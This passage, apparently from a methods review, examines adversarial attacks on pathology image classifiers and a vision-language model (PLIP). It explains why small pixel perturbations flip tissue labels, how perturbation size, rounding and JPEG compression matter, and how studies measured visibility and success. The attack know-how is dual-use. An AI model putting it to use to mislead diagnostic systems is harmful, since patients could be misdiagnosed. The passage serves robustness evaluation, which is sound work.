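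The checks also take time. On ResNet, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds per tile for FGSM, 2.5 for PGD and 32 for Square Attack. AutoAttack took only 5.3 seconds, even though it includes Square Attack. This is possible if the earlier attacks had already succeeded on most tiles, or if Square Attack made fewer queries inside the ensemble than alone. Readers can tell which if a report lists the ensemble's attacks, losses and query limits. For a large set of patches, a practical compromise is to run PGD on all of them and Square Attack on a random sample of those still classified correctly.

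## Why a small change in many pixels changes the predicted tissue

A tissue classifier takes 150,528 numbers from each 224-by-224-pixel color patch, so tiny changes to many of them can together have a large effect on its output. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear models, and it is still the easiest way to see why PGD succeeds where random noise fails. It does not explain why training makes networks so sensitive to particular faint patterns. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and most of their evidence comes from everyday photographs.

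### Many small changes add up

Take a classifier that chooses between tumour and normal mucosa with a single weighted sum:

s(x) = w·x + b = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

The score s is the normal mucosa logit minus the tumour logit, so a positive score means normal mucosa. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. As in FGSM, the best choice within ±ε moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

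ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001, with a mixture of signs. The sizes sum to 150.5, so shifting every value by one grey level (1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale) in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 150.5 / 255 ≈ 0.59. The tumour patch in the earlier example had a logit of 4 for tumour and 2 for normal mucosa, which gives a score of −2. Shifting every value by four grey levels would be enough to change its label. Shifting only one of the 150,528 values by four grey levels would change the score by only 0.000016.

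Random noise has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value goes up or down by ε at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. The typical net change (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values. For one grey level, it is ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.0015.

| Change to every value | Score shift, best signs | Typical score shift, random signs |
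|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 0.59 | 0.0015 |
| 4 grey levels | 2.4 | 0.006 |
| 8 grey levels | 4.7 | 0.012 |
| 20 grey levels | 11.8 | 0.030 |

The best perturbation is 388 times as effective as one of the same size with random signs. If the best perturbation changes every value by one grey level, random noise would have to change every value by 388 grey levels to have the same effect, which is more than the whole range of the image.

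Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. By this formula, larger patches should be easier to attack if the weights stay the same size, but a network trained on 512-pixel patches may well learn smaller weights.

The simplest experiment in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, which allows a large change to each pixel but leaves the digits readable to people. Logistic regression has no hidden layers and a linear decision boundary, so an attack can work without depth or a highly irregular boundary. The best perturbation didn't look like a 3 or a 7, which helps explain why a pattern that changes a tissue label need not look like tissue.

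### Where the linear account stops holding

In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to the image acts like the weights of a linear model, but it changes as the image changes. Many convolutional networks consist largely of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. When a unit switches on or off, the image enters a new linear region with a different gradient.

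Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, located every point where a network switches from one linear region to another along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. They did this for networks that classify handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images. The lines crossed many regions, so the linear account is not literally true. For normally trained networks on one of the two image sets, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. Different regions can still have similar gradients, but the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

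They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. That seems right for a prediction made from a single gradient, but the adding-up argument survives in a weaker form. For any smooth or piecewise linear score,

s(x + δ) − s(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇s(x + tδ) · δ dt

At each point between the original image and the perturbed one, the effect on the loss is still a sum over 150,528 values, weighted by the gradient at that point. A tester can see how far FGSM's linear approximation holds for a particular tissue classifier by comparing the predicted rise in the loss, Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, with the actual rise for perturbations of one and eight grey levels.

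Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks. This seems to conflict with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". A nearly linear network can be robust if its gradient is small, since the shift in its output depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An explanation of the vulnerability therefore has to account for why ordinary training makes that sum so large.

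### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the problem comes from the data, because images contain faint patterns that predict the label and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern without changing anything a person would notice.

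They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, there are two conditions:

useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E is the average over all images. A useful feature has the same sign as the label on average. A robustly useful feature still has the same sign as the label on average after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

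For a linear feature, the worst perturbation lowers y · f(x) by ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|, the same sum as in the linear account, if we ignore the clipping of pixel values to the valid range. As an invented example, suppose a fine texture in the nuclei has a usefulness of 0.8, and an attack within ±ε can lower it by 3. Its worst-case value is then −2.2, so the texture points to the wrong class. The share of the patch that nuclei cover might have a usefulness of 0.7, which the attack can lower by only 0.1, to 0.6. Ordinary training would still favour the texture, because it is slightly more predictive and the training loss does not penalise its fragility.

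To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 image so that a standard network predicted a chosen target class, then relabelled the image as that class. A picture of a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

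The targets in that version were random, so a little visible information about the new class could have leaked into the images. A second version ruled this out by giving all images of one class the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would then have misclassified ordinary test images, but the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. The perturbations must have contained information about the target classes that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

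### Rival explanations

Several other accounts are in circulation. They make different predictions, although more than one may be true of the same network.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Non-robust features | perturbations carry patterns that also help to classify new, unaltered images |
| Overfitting to too little training data | perturbations exploit accidents of the training set and teach nothing about new images |
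| High-dimensional geometry | any classifier of images this large has a boundary close to most of them |
| Model-specific bugs | a perturbation fools one trained network, but not another trained the same way from a different random start |

The relabelling experiment is evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation, because chance patterns in the training set would not have helped the new network classify test images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that different models often give the same wrong label to the same altered image. When a deep network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which unrelated errors would not produce. More data could still help, since a network may need more images to learn robust patterns than to learn merely accurate ones.

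Saying that the decision boundary lies close to the data partly restates the problem. In the linear example, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by Σ|wᵢ|, or 3.4 grey levels for the tumour patch, which is simply the change per pixel that an attack needs. High dimension makes such closeness possible but not unavoidable, since networks that take images of the same size can differ greatly in robustness. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report 61.6% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 2.0% for another network on the same task.

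The 2.0% score also weakens the evidence from a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They made a "robustified" training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on it produced considerable robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated this, found far less robustness than adversarial training gives, and concluded that the robustified images still contain non-robust features. Their repeat of the relabelling experiment agreed more closely with the original, as the new networks again learned to classify ordinary test images.

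Crawford and colleagues then tried to distinguish attacks that exploit features from attacks that exploit bugs. They trained four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' probabilities. They measured how far an attack moved this average and divided that by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

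At small perturbation limits, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs, but at larger limits most used features that the networks shared. The two kinds also responded differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary PGD images at ε = 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time after these transformations, while images made to fool only one network did so 3.9% of the time and mostly returned to their original label. The method assumes that whatever transfers between networks is a feature of the data, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features. The same check on a tissue classifier requires only a few retrained copies. If a patch altered by one grey level fools one copy and none of the others, the cause is probably that copy's training run rather than H&E images in general.

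Others accept the experiments but dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Pathology foundation models, which learn mostly without class labels, are also vulnerable, but this doesn't settle the dispute because a network can be sensitive to a pattern that is useless to it.

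*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless artefacts. In an H&E patch, the small parts might be the edge of a nucleus or the grain of its chromatin, while the meaningless artefacts would include JPEG artefacts like those in the colorectal patches. If the features do respond to small parts of real structures, an attack could disturb diagnostic structures at a scale too fine for a pathologist to notice.

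The relabelling experiment would be easy to repeat on tissue images. A tester could perturb the 100,000 colorectal patches towards wrong classes, relabel them accordingly, train a new network on them and test it on the 7,180 unaltered patches from other patients. Accuracy well above chance would show that the perturbations contain patterns that generalise across patients. The tissue studies provide less direct evidence.

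### What the tissue studies measured

Foote and colleagues plotted the features from the second-to-last layer of their breast tumour classifier using UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep similar points together. Attacked tumour patches that the model called non-tumour lay closer to unattacked non-tumour patches than to unattacked tumour patches, and the reverse held for attacked non-tumour patches. They also plotted one patch after every step of the attack. It moved from the tumour group towards the non-tumour group and settled among the other attacked patches there.

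Foote and colleagues interpret the measured positions on the map as evidence that the attack fools the model rather than merely obscuring the image with noise. Some movement was inevitable because the last layer computes the label from these features, so the label could not have changed unless they did. The attacked patches also ended up near real patches of the other class instead of in an empty part of the map, which is more informative. However, the map comes from the attacked network, so a bug in that network could produce the same picture. Passing the attacked patches through a separately trained network would help determine whether such a bug is responsible.

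When Wang and colleagues added one fixed pattern to colorectal patches, the nine tissue classes, well separated before the attack, merged on the UMAP plot. On a principal component analysis plot, the attacked features formed a single tight cluster. These results differ from Foote and colleagues' because Wang and colleagues' attack did not aim for another class.

They found that a linear classifier trained on clean features fails on attacked ones. This does not establish their stronger claim that the features collapse and are no longer linearly separable. If the fixed pattern moved all the features in roughly the same direction, the old classifier would fail even though the classes were still separable. Training a new linear classifier on the attacked features would show how much information remained.

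As a control, Wang and colleagues also added a pattern of random values between −20 and +20 grey levels to the patches. This barely changed the accuracy of the foundation models, whereas the optimised pattern with the same limit reduced the accuracy of the model used to make it to near chance. The result agrees with the linear example, in which random changes of plus or minus 20 grey levels shift the score by only 0.03. It also shows that not every change of this size confuses the models. Foote and colleagues report no such control.

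Both patterns had the same limit of ±20 grey levels, but the optimised one was probably stronger. Uniform random values between −20 and +20 have a root-mean-square size of 11.5 grey levels, while many values in the optimised pattern were at or near ±20. The optimised pattern could be at most 1.7 times as strong, which is too little to explain the gap in accuracy, but shuffling its pixels would have given a control of equal strength. The result is also weak evidence about the effects of new scanners or stains. These tend to shift neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may not cancel as those of independent noise do.

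Judging by eye, Wang and colleagues report that the optimised pattern contained small dark structures resembling scattered cell nuclei. Their explanation is that all pathology foundation models learn to attend to nuclei, so false nuclei distract them. This is plausible, but they don't report running a nucleus detector on the pattern or testing unoptimised nucleus-shaped noise.

The pattern also shows a faint grid, which the researchers attribute to the way vision transformers cut the image into squares. Their procedure may also have contributed, because at every step it hid a random half of the pattern in tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, the same size as the transformers' squares. Each tile covers 7 µm of tissue, roughly the width of a lymphocyte's nucleus, so the tiling might also have influenced the size of the dark structures. Comparing patterns made with and without the hidden tiles would help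 to settle this. The grid can't fully explain the attack's success, because the pattern also lowered the accuracy of two convolutional pathology networks.

In all the models Wang and colleagues evaluated, the attack was less effective on smooth muscle than on other tissue. They suggest that fine noise disrupts muscle less because its texture is dense and uniform. But bare glass is more uniform than any tissue, and they don't single it out as resistant. Another possible explanation is that the attack sends most patches to a region of feature space that the classifier labels as muscle, so muscle patches keep their correct label by default. The wrong predictions were scattered over many classes, which makes this less likely, though the scatter varied between models. Counting how many patches from the other eight classes were labeled "muscle" would test this directly.

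A blurring filter removed most of the original pattern's effect, which supports the view that the pattern works through fine detail. But accuracy fell sharply again when Wang and colleagues optimised a new pattern with the filter in place, so the models are evidently sensitive to coarser patterns too.

### Why an attack can reach a chosen class

A targeted attack has to do more than lower the score of the true class. The target's logit must end up above all eight others. In a linear model with weights w_t for the target and w_y for the true class, the best perturbation within ±ε closes the gap between the two by

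ε · Σᵢ |w_t,ᵢ − w_y,ᵢ|

The attack has only eight conditions to meet and 150,528 values to adjust. A perturbation matched to the difference between the tumour and normal mucosa weights affects a third class's score only as random noise would, provided that class's weights are unrelated to the perturbation. If the weights are the same size as before, each grey level of perturbation closes the gap between the tumour and normal mucosa scores by 0.59 and typically moves the third score by about 0.0015.

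Some real classes look alike, such as stroma and smooth muscle, which are both pink and fibrous, so raising one score may raise the other. The size of the change needed also depends on the starting gap between the logits. In the nine-class example, the tumour logit was 2 above normal mucosa and 4 above the remaining classes. If all the weight differences were equal, changing the prediction to normal mucosa would take 3.4 grey levels, and changing it to any of the remaining classes would take 6.8.

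When Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from random noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, the step always succeeded for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. Such differences between classes can disappear with repeated steps and a larger limit on pixel changes. Crawford and colleagues' 100-step PGD attack at ε = 16/255 made the classifier assign every CIFAR-10 test image its randomly chosen wrong label. A tissue test with a small limit should therefore report success for each pair of true and target classes, because an average could hide how easily the attack changes a prediction from tumour to normal mucosa.

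If a new network can learn "cat" from perturbed images of dogs, as in the relabelling experiment, then an attack aimed at "cat" must add some of the patterns that networks use to recognise real cats, as well as suppress those for "dog".

### Why a convincing heat map does not show robustness

A saliency map colours each pixel by the size of the gradient there, so a small change would affect the score most in the bright areas. In Foote and colleagues' experiments, tiny perturbations changed the classifier's predictions even though its maps highlighted tumour cells on unaltered patches. After an attack that changed the prediction from tumour to non-tumour, the bright areas moved off the tumour cells, and after the opposite attack they moved onto non-tumour cells. Foote and colleagues conclude that a convincing map does not by itself show that a model relies on robust features.

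Under the linear account, the map can highlight tumour nuclei even when most of the attack's effect comes from elsewhere in the patch. Suppose that 5% of the values in a patch, all in tumour nuclei, each have a weight of 0.01 and the other 95% each have a weight of 0.001. The nuclei appear ten times brighter on the map, and the rest looks almost black. With a perturbation of one grey level, the nuclei contribute 0.30 to the shift in the score and the dark area contributes 0.56, nearly two thirds of the total.

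Even a sensitivity map that highlighted only the nuclei would not show which pattern the network uses there, because the shape of a nucleus and a faint texture inside it highlight the same pixels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more broadly that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

Attention maps, which show how much information each square of the image passes on inside a vision transformer, have similar limits. *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* compares PLIP's attention maps before and after targeted PGD for a lymphocyte patch and a normal mucosa patch. Attention concentrated on cell structures before the attack, then weakened there and strengthened in the surrounding areas. The paper compares the maps by eye, without measuring the shift or including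 a map for random noise of the same size, so the maps illustrate a change but do not show that it caused the wrong label.

Wang and colleagues' "attention maps" plot the cosine similarity between the vector for each small square and the vector that summarises the whole patch, rather than attention. For fat, lymphocytes and normal mucosa, the maps followed the tissue structures before the attack and became scattered after it. Wang and colleagues call this direct evidence that the attack damages the model's local features. However, the attack works by changing the summary vector, so the maps could become scattered even if the vectors for the squares had barely changed. Comparing each square's vector before and after the attack would measure the local damage.

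## Choosing the size of the change and checking whether it can be seen

Because small changes add up over a patch's 150,528 values, an attack can succeed with an ε so small that an ordinary image file cannot store the altered patch. A larger ε avoids that problem but may leave visible noise. To check for either problem, a tester has to convert ε to grey levels, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 that a standard 8-bit file uses to record each colour channel.

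### Converting ε to grey levels

On the 0 to 1 scale, the conversion is ε × 255.

| ε (0 to 1) | Grey levels | Where it occurs | Evidence for the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, low | assumed |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | same study, medium | assumed |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | same study, high | assumed |
| 0.0020 | 0.5 | Foote and colleagues, L∞ test | implied by their wording |
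| 0.0039 | 1 | smallest change an 8-bit file can hold | by definition |
| 8/255 | 8 | common limit for everyday photographs | in the fraction |
| 20/255 | 20 | Wang and colleagues | their step-size formula |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, very high | assumed |

Wang and colleagues limit the change to 20 grey levels. The unit is clear because their formula for the step size divides the limit by 255, and they clip the attacked images to the range 0 to 255. Foote and colleagues give a limit of 0.5 and describe it as the smallest change that alters a pixel value, which makes sense only if the unit is grey levels.

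The article by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues doesn't state the scale of its ε values. They can't be grey levels, because a doctor detected noise at around ε = 0.19 and ordinary screens can't show a fifth of a grey level. They could apply to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, in which case 0.0015 means 0.38 grey levels and 0.1 means 25.5. They could also apply after input normalisation, where the usual ImageNet constant for red would make them 0.09 and 5.8 grey levels. The three small limits are below half a grey level in both cases.

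The methods section of *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* gives no ε for the attack on PLIP, but its nine example images are labelled ε = 0.3, with no scale stated. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this would allow changes of up to 76.5 grey levels, nearly a third of the full range.

### What survives saving to a file

Suppose an attack raises a pixel's red value from 120 to 120.38. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the patch rounds the value back to 120. A decrease to 119.62 is also rounded back to 120. If the original patch consists of whole grey levels, rounding removes every change smaller than 0.5 and restores the original exactly. The three small limits that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used therefore produce working attacks only when the attacker passes unrounded values straight to the model, not when the attacker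 replaces a stored 8-bit patch.

Some conversion code drops the decimals instead of rounding. A value of 120 that the attack raised to 120.38 goes back to 120, but one it lowered to 119.62 becomes 119, a full grey level below the original. In the linear example with weights of 0.001, changing all values by 0.38 shifts the score by 0.23. Dropping the decimals increases the shift to 0.30, assuming half the weights are negative. Saving the image this way can therefore make an attack stronger than its stated ε implies.

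Rounding also fails to restore the original if the patch already contained fractions, for example after software shrank a 512-pixel tile to 224 pixels and kept the decimals. A value of 120.3 would normally round to 120, but after an increase of 0.38 it rounds to 121. If the fractions are evenly distributed, about 38% of the rounded values shift by one grey level in the direction the attacker wanted, so the total effect on a linear score is nearly the same as before rounding.

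An attacker can produce the same result on purpose by changing 38% of the values by one whole grey level. So rounding defeats a particular set of attacked images, but it doesn't show that the model is safe against attacked images stored in a file. Such an attack changes no value by more than 1/255, so 1/255 is a sensible lowest ε for testing stored images. Testing at 2, 4 and 8 grey levels as well shows how quickly the model fails as ε increases. Tests with a smaller ε can still measure the model's sensitivity, as long as the report says that no 8-bit file could contain the change.

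Foote and colleagues' limit of 0.5 is exactly on the rounding boundary. The programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch round halves to the nearest even number, so 120.5 becomes 120 and 121.5 becomes 122. A change of exactly 0.5 would therefore survive only where the original value was odd, and any smaller change would disappear. Their update used the gradient itself instead of its sign, so many values probably changed by less than 0.5. All their attacks succeeded at this setting, but they don't report saving the patches, reloading them and classifying them again.

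Rounding hardly matters at larger limits. With a limit of 20 grey levels, the best perturbation shifts the linear score by 11.8, while rounding shifts it by about 0.0004 because the errors mostly cancel.

JPEG compression, which slide scanners commonly apply, discards more. It separates brightness from colour, often halves the colour resolution, and cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. With the standard brightness table at quality 90, the steps range from 2 for some coarse patterns to 24 for one of the finest.

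A perturbation within ±ε grey levels can change the strength of any one of JPEG's 64 patterns by at most 8ε, or by about ε if it spreads evenly over all of them. At ε = 0.38, an even spread changes each pattern by about 0.38, well below half the smallest rounding step. If the patch had already been compressed with the same JPEG settings and block positions, compressing it again would remove nearly all of such a perturbation. At ε = 20, much of the brightness change should survive JPEG compression at quality 90, although stronger compression would remove its finest detail.

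These figures follow from the format and do not measure how many labels would stay wrong after compression. Foote and colleagues did not test compression. A tester can measure this for a given laboratory by saving the attacked patches in its format, reloading them and running the classifier again. The unattacked patches need the same treatment, since compression alone may change some labels.

### Two tests with doctors

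The four tissue studies support their claims about whether the changes can be seen with different evidence: one doctor's ability to spot noise, one pathologist's diagnoses, a computed similarity score, and the researchers' own impression of the images.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested whether a doctor could see the noise. They picked three kidney-cancer tiles at random and attacked each with PGD at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5, once using the ResNet and once using the vision transformer. A medical doctor who did not know the strengths marked each image as "noise detectable" or "no noise detectable". A logistic curve fitted to the answers gave a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for noise made on the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer.

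On the 0 to 1 scale, these thresholds correspond to 48 and 33 grey levels, which seems high for noise on a still image. PGD may have changed the pixels by much less than the ε it was allowed. If ε applied after input normalisation, the thresholds would be only about 11 and 8 grey levels. A doctor who says "detectable" only when certain will also produce a higher threshold than one who guesses. Reporting the measured change in the saved images would remove the first two uncertainties.

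The threshold on a fitted curve of this kind usually marks the strength at which the observer says "detectable" half the time, so weaker changes can still be seen some of the time. Elsewhere in the article, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues place ε = 0.1 "at the threshold for human perception", although both measured thresholds are higher. Patches attacked under their three small limits need no test with an observer, because an 8-bit screen would normally show them as identical to the originals.

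The lower threshold for the transformer suggests that changes with the same ε may not be equally visible. The transformer's noise lined up with the borders of the square patches the network divides the image into, which may make it easier to spot than the ResNet's less regular noise. But with only one doctor and three tiles, the difference could also be due to chance.

Foote and colleagues instead tested whether the attack would change a pathologist's diagnosis. They used 20 breast tumour patches that the model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A pathologist, blind to the labels, judged the originals and the attacked copies by the rule used to build the dataset, under which a patch with five or more tumour cells counts as tumour. The researchers prepared every pair twice to allow for the pathologist's inconsistency.

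| | Originals called tumour | Attacked copies called tumour |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second set | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The attack had no measurable effect on the pathologist, whose answers on the original patches varied just as much between the two sets. With only 20 patches, however, the true rate of changed diagnoses could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if no labels had changed. All 20 patches contained tumour, so the test did not cover healthy tissue, which an attack might make look malignant. The totals are also not enough to determine whether the pathologist missed the same patches each time.

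This test doesn't fully support the abstract's description of the perturbations as "imperceptible to lay humans and trained pathologists alike". The pathologist counted tumour cells and did not have to say whether an image looked altered. People can recognise a tumour through obvious noise, so an unchanged diagnosis doesn't show that the attack was invisible. The paper also doesn't say which ε produced these patches. If it was below half a grey level, the screen may have shown the pathologist two identical images, in which case the diagnosis had no visible reason to change.

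Conversely, a perturbation that slightly blurred the edges of nuclei might affect a diagnosis without looking like noise to anyone. A laboratory that needs to rule out both problems has to run two tests. A strict test of visibility is to show an observer the original and the attacked copy side by side and ask which one was altered. Guessing gives 50% on average, so a score of 26 or more in 40 pairs would be evidence that the observer can see the change. Adding pairs with random noise of the same size would show whether the attack pattern is easier to see than such noise.

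### What a high SSIM score means

The study of PLIP describes no human test and relies on the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For the same window in the original patch x and the attacked patch y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. In grey-level units they are normally 6.5 and 58.5. Identical images score 1.

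*Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack* reports that most similarity scores were above 0.90, and the nine example images score between about 0.94 and 0.99. The attack's two stated aims were high similarity and a wrong label, so these scores confirm that it achieved the first. But nobody has shown that pathologists stop noticing changes in H&E patches at 0.90.

The texture of the tissue also affects the score. If the added noise is unrelated to the tissue, has a mean of zero and a root-mean-square size of s, the formula simplifies to

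SSIM = (2σₓ² + C₂) / (2σₓ² + s² + C₂)

With s = 20 grey levels, a window full of nuclei with a standard deviation of 50 scores 0.93, while a window of almost uniform bare glass with a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.14. Part of this difference is justified, because busy texture hides noise from the eye. But the average can hide a local defect. If 95% of the windows are unchanged and the rest score 0.2, the whole patch still scores 0.96. SSIM computed on greyscale versions of the images also misses some colour changes. For example, raising red by 20 grey levels and lowering green by about 10 leaves the brightness almost the same, even though the two dyes are distinguished by colour.

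The scores also bear on the unexplained ε of 0.3, which is equivalent to 76.5 grey levels. One of the nine examples is a patch of bare glass, and by the simplified formula such a patch can reach 0.94 only if the root-mean-square change is about 2 grey levels or less. The attack evidently changed that patch by far less than 76.5 grey levels, unless the SSIM calculation was wrong. An error is possible because the constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the pixel range the user enters. If someone enters 255 for images stored on the 0 to 1 scale, the constants become much larger than the other terms, and even noise of ±0.3 scores above 0.99. An SSIM figure is hard to interpret without that range and the measured change in grey levels.

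### Is the universal perturbation at 20 grey levels invisible?

Wang and colleagues call their universal perturbation "visually imperceptible". They support this with side-by-side images of fat, lymphocytes and normal mucosa, though there they say more cautiously that the altered images are "almost indistinguishable" from the originals. The article describes no test with observers. They also write that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" in patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides. The phrase could be loose wording, but taken literally it contradicts their claim for at least one dataset. They acknowledge that the attack becomes noticeable as ε grows, but do not say at what value this begins.

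The thresholds from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues can't settle whether a change of up to 20 grey levels is visible. If they apply to pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, they equal 33 and 48 grey levels, and a limit of 20 would be safely below both. If they apply after input normalisation, they equal about 8 and 11, and 20 would be well above both. The universal perturbation also has a different pattern from the perturbations in their study, with a faint grid and nucleus-like dark spots.

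Because of those features, the pattern's visibility depends on where it falls. Dark spots could go unnoticed among real nuclei but stand out on glass or fat, which have little texture to hide them. Repetition may also make the pattern easier to notice. In their whole-slide experiment, Wang and colleagues added it to every patch from a slide, so a pathologist scrolling across the attacked image would see the same marks repeatedly. An observer test on single patches would not capture this effect. If the spots do look like nuclei, the pathologist should count the lymphocytes in the original and the attacked copy, as well as judge whether the image looks noisy.

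## Measuring success when each image gets its own perturbation

Researchers who attack tissue images one at a time have reported success rates from below 1% to 100%. They use different models and perturbation limits, but they also count success differently, so two papers could report quite different percentages for the same attack on the same classifier.

### Which images count

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 patches correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 540 of those 900. The attack also changes the labels of 20 of the other 100 patches from one wrong label to another.

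| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success among correctly classified patches | 540 / 900 | 60% |
| Success among all patches | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| Labels that changed | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Wrong labels after the attack | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Robust accuracy | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified image, which leads to the 60%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the paper behind FAB, uses robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains when an attacker may change every test image within ε. The two are related:

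robust accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − success among correctly classified patches)

In the example, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Dividing by all patches makes an inaccurate model look robust, since an attack on a model that is right 55% of the time can't have a success rate above 55%. Counting every wrong label as a success has the opposite effect, because it includes errors the model would have made anyway. In the example, that rate would be 10% before the attack. Robust accuracy is better for choosing between two models, while the success rate among correctly classified patches is better for judging an attack. If a paper gives the accuracy before the attack, readers can convert one into the other.

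A targeted test also has to leave out patches that truly belong to the target class and patches that the model already assigns to it. Otherwise, some attacks will count as successes without changing the model's prediction.

### Two tests in which every attack succeeded

Foote and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that separated tumour from non-tumour breast patches in PanNuke, a public collection with labelled cell nuclei from 19 tissues. In five rounds of three-fold cross-validation, the classifier reached a mean accuracy of 89% and an AUROC of 0.96. PGD changed the label every time, even when it could alter only 20% of a patch's 50,176 pixels. It also succeeded when no value could move by more than 0.5 grey levels, a change that may be lost when the patch is saved to a file.

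The model misclassified about 11% of patches before any attack, so if those errors count as failed attacks, a 100% success rate can't be a percentage of all patches. Foote and colleagues probably attacked only correctly classified patches, as they did when they tested their universal perturbation, but they don't say so for the single-image attacks.

The result shows that the classifier is fragile, but not how fragile. If every attack succeeds at the smallest ε tested, the test can't show which patches are hardest to attack or whether another network would be more robust. Lowering ε until some attacks fail would reveal both. Another option would be to search for the smallest successful perturbation for each patch, as FAB does, and report the median.

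Poojitha Thota, Jai Prakash Veerla and colleagues describe the attack on PLIP in *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*. They used the 7,180 colorectal patches and aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class. The success rate reached 100% for all nine tissue classes by the tenth step. In their nine example images, PLIP's confidence in the original label ranged from about 50% to 95% before the attack, and its confidence in the wrong label was about 98% every time after it. The uniform 98% would fit an attack that stops at a set confidence, but the paper doesn't describe a stopping rule.

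The paper omits the step size and gives ε as 0.3 without stating the pixel scale, so it is hard to tell how demanding this test was. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, nearly any undefended classifier would fail at that ε. The front page of the code repository, *VLM Adv Attack*, only repeats the abstract, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for the settings in the code.

Thota and colleagues also don't report PLIP's accuracy before the attack. They describe its predictions on the original images as consistently accurate, so they may have attacked only patches that PLIP had classified correctly. Nine classes give 72 possible pairs of true and target class, but the success curves show only one line per class. In one of the nine examples, PLIP misses a cancer by labelling a tumour patch as lymphocytes after the attack. No attacked patch is labelled as normal mucosa, so the paper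 gives no example of a tumour classified as healthy bowel lining. The researchers report similar misclassifications when they attacked a second vision-language model, BiomedCLIP, but they mark these results "data not shown", so they can't count as a measurement.

### Kidney and stomach cancer

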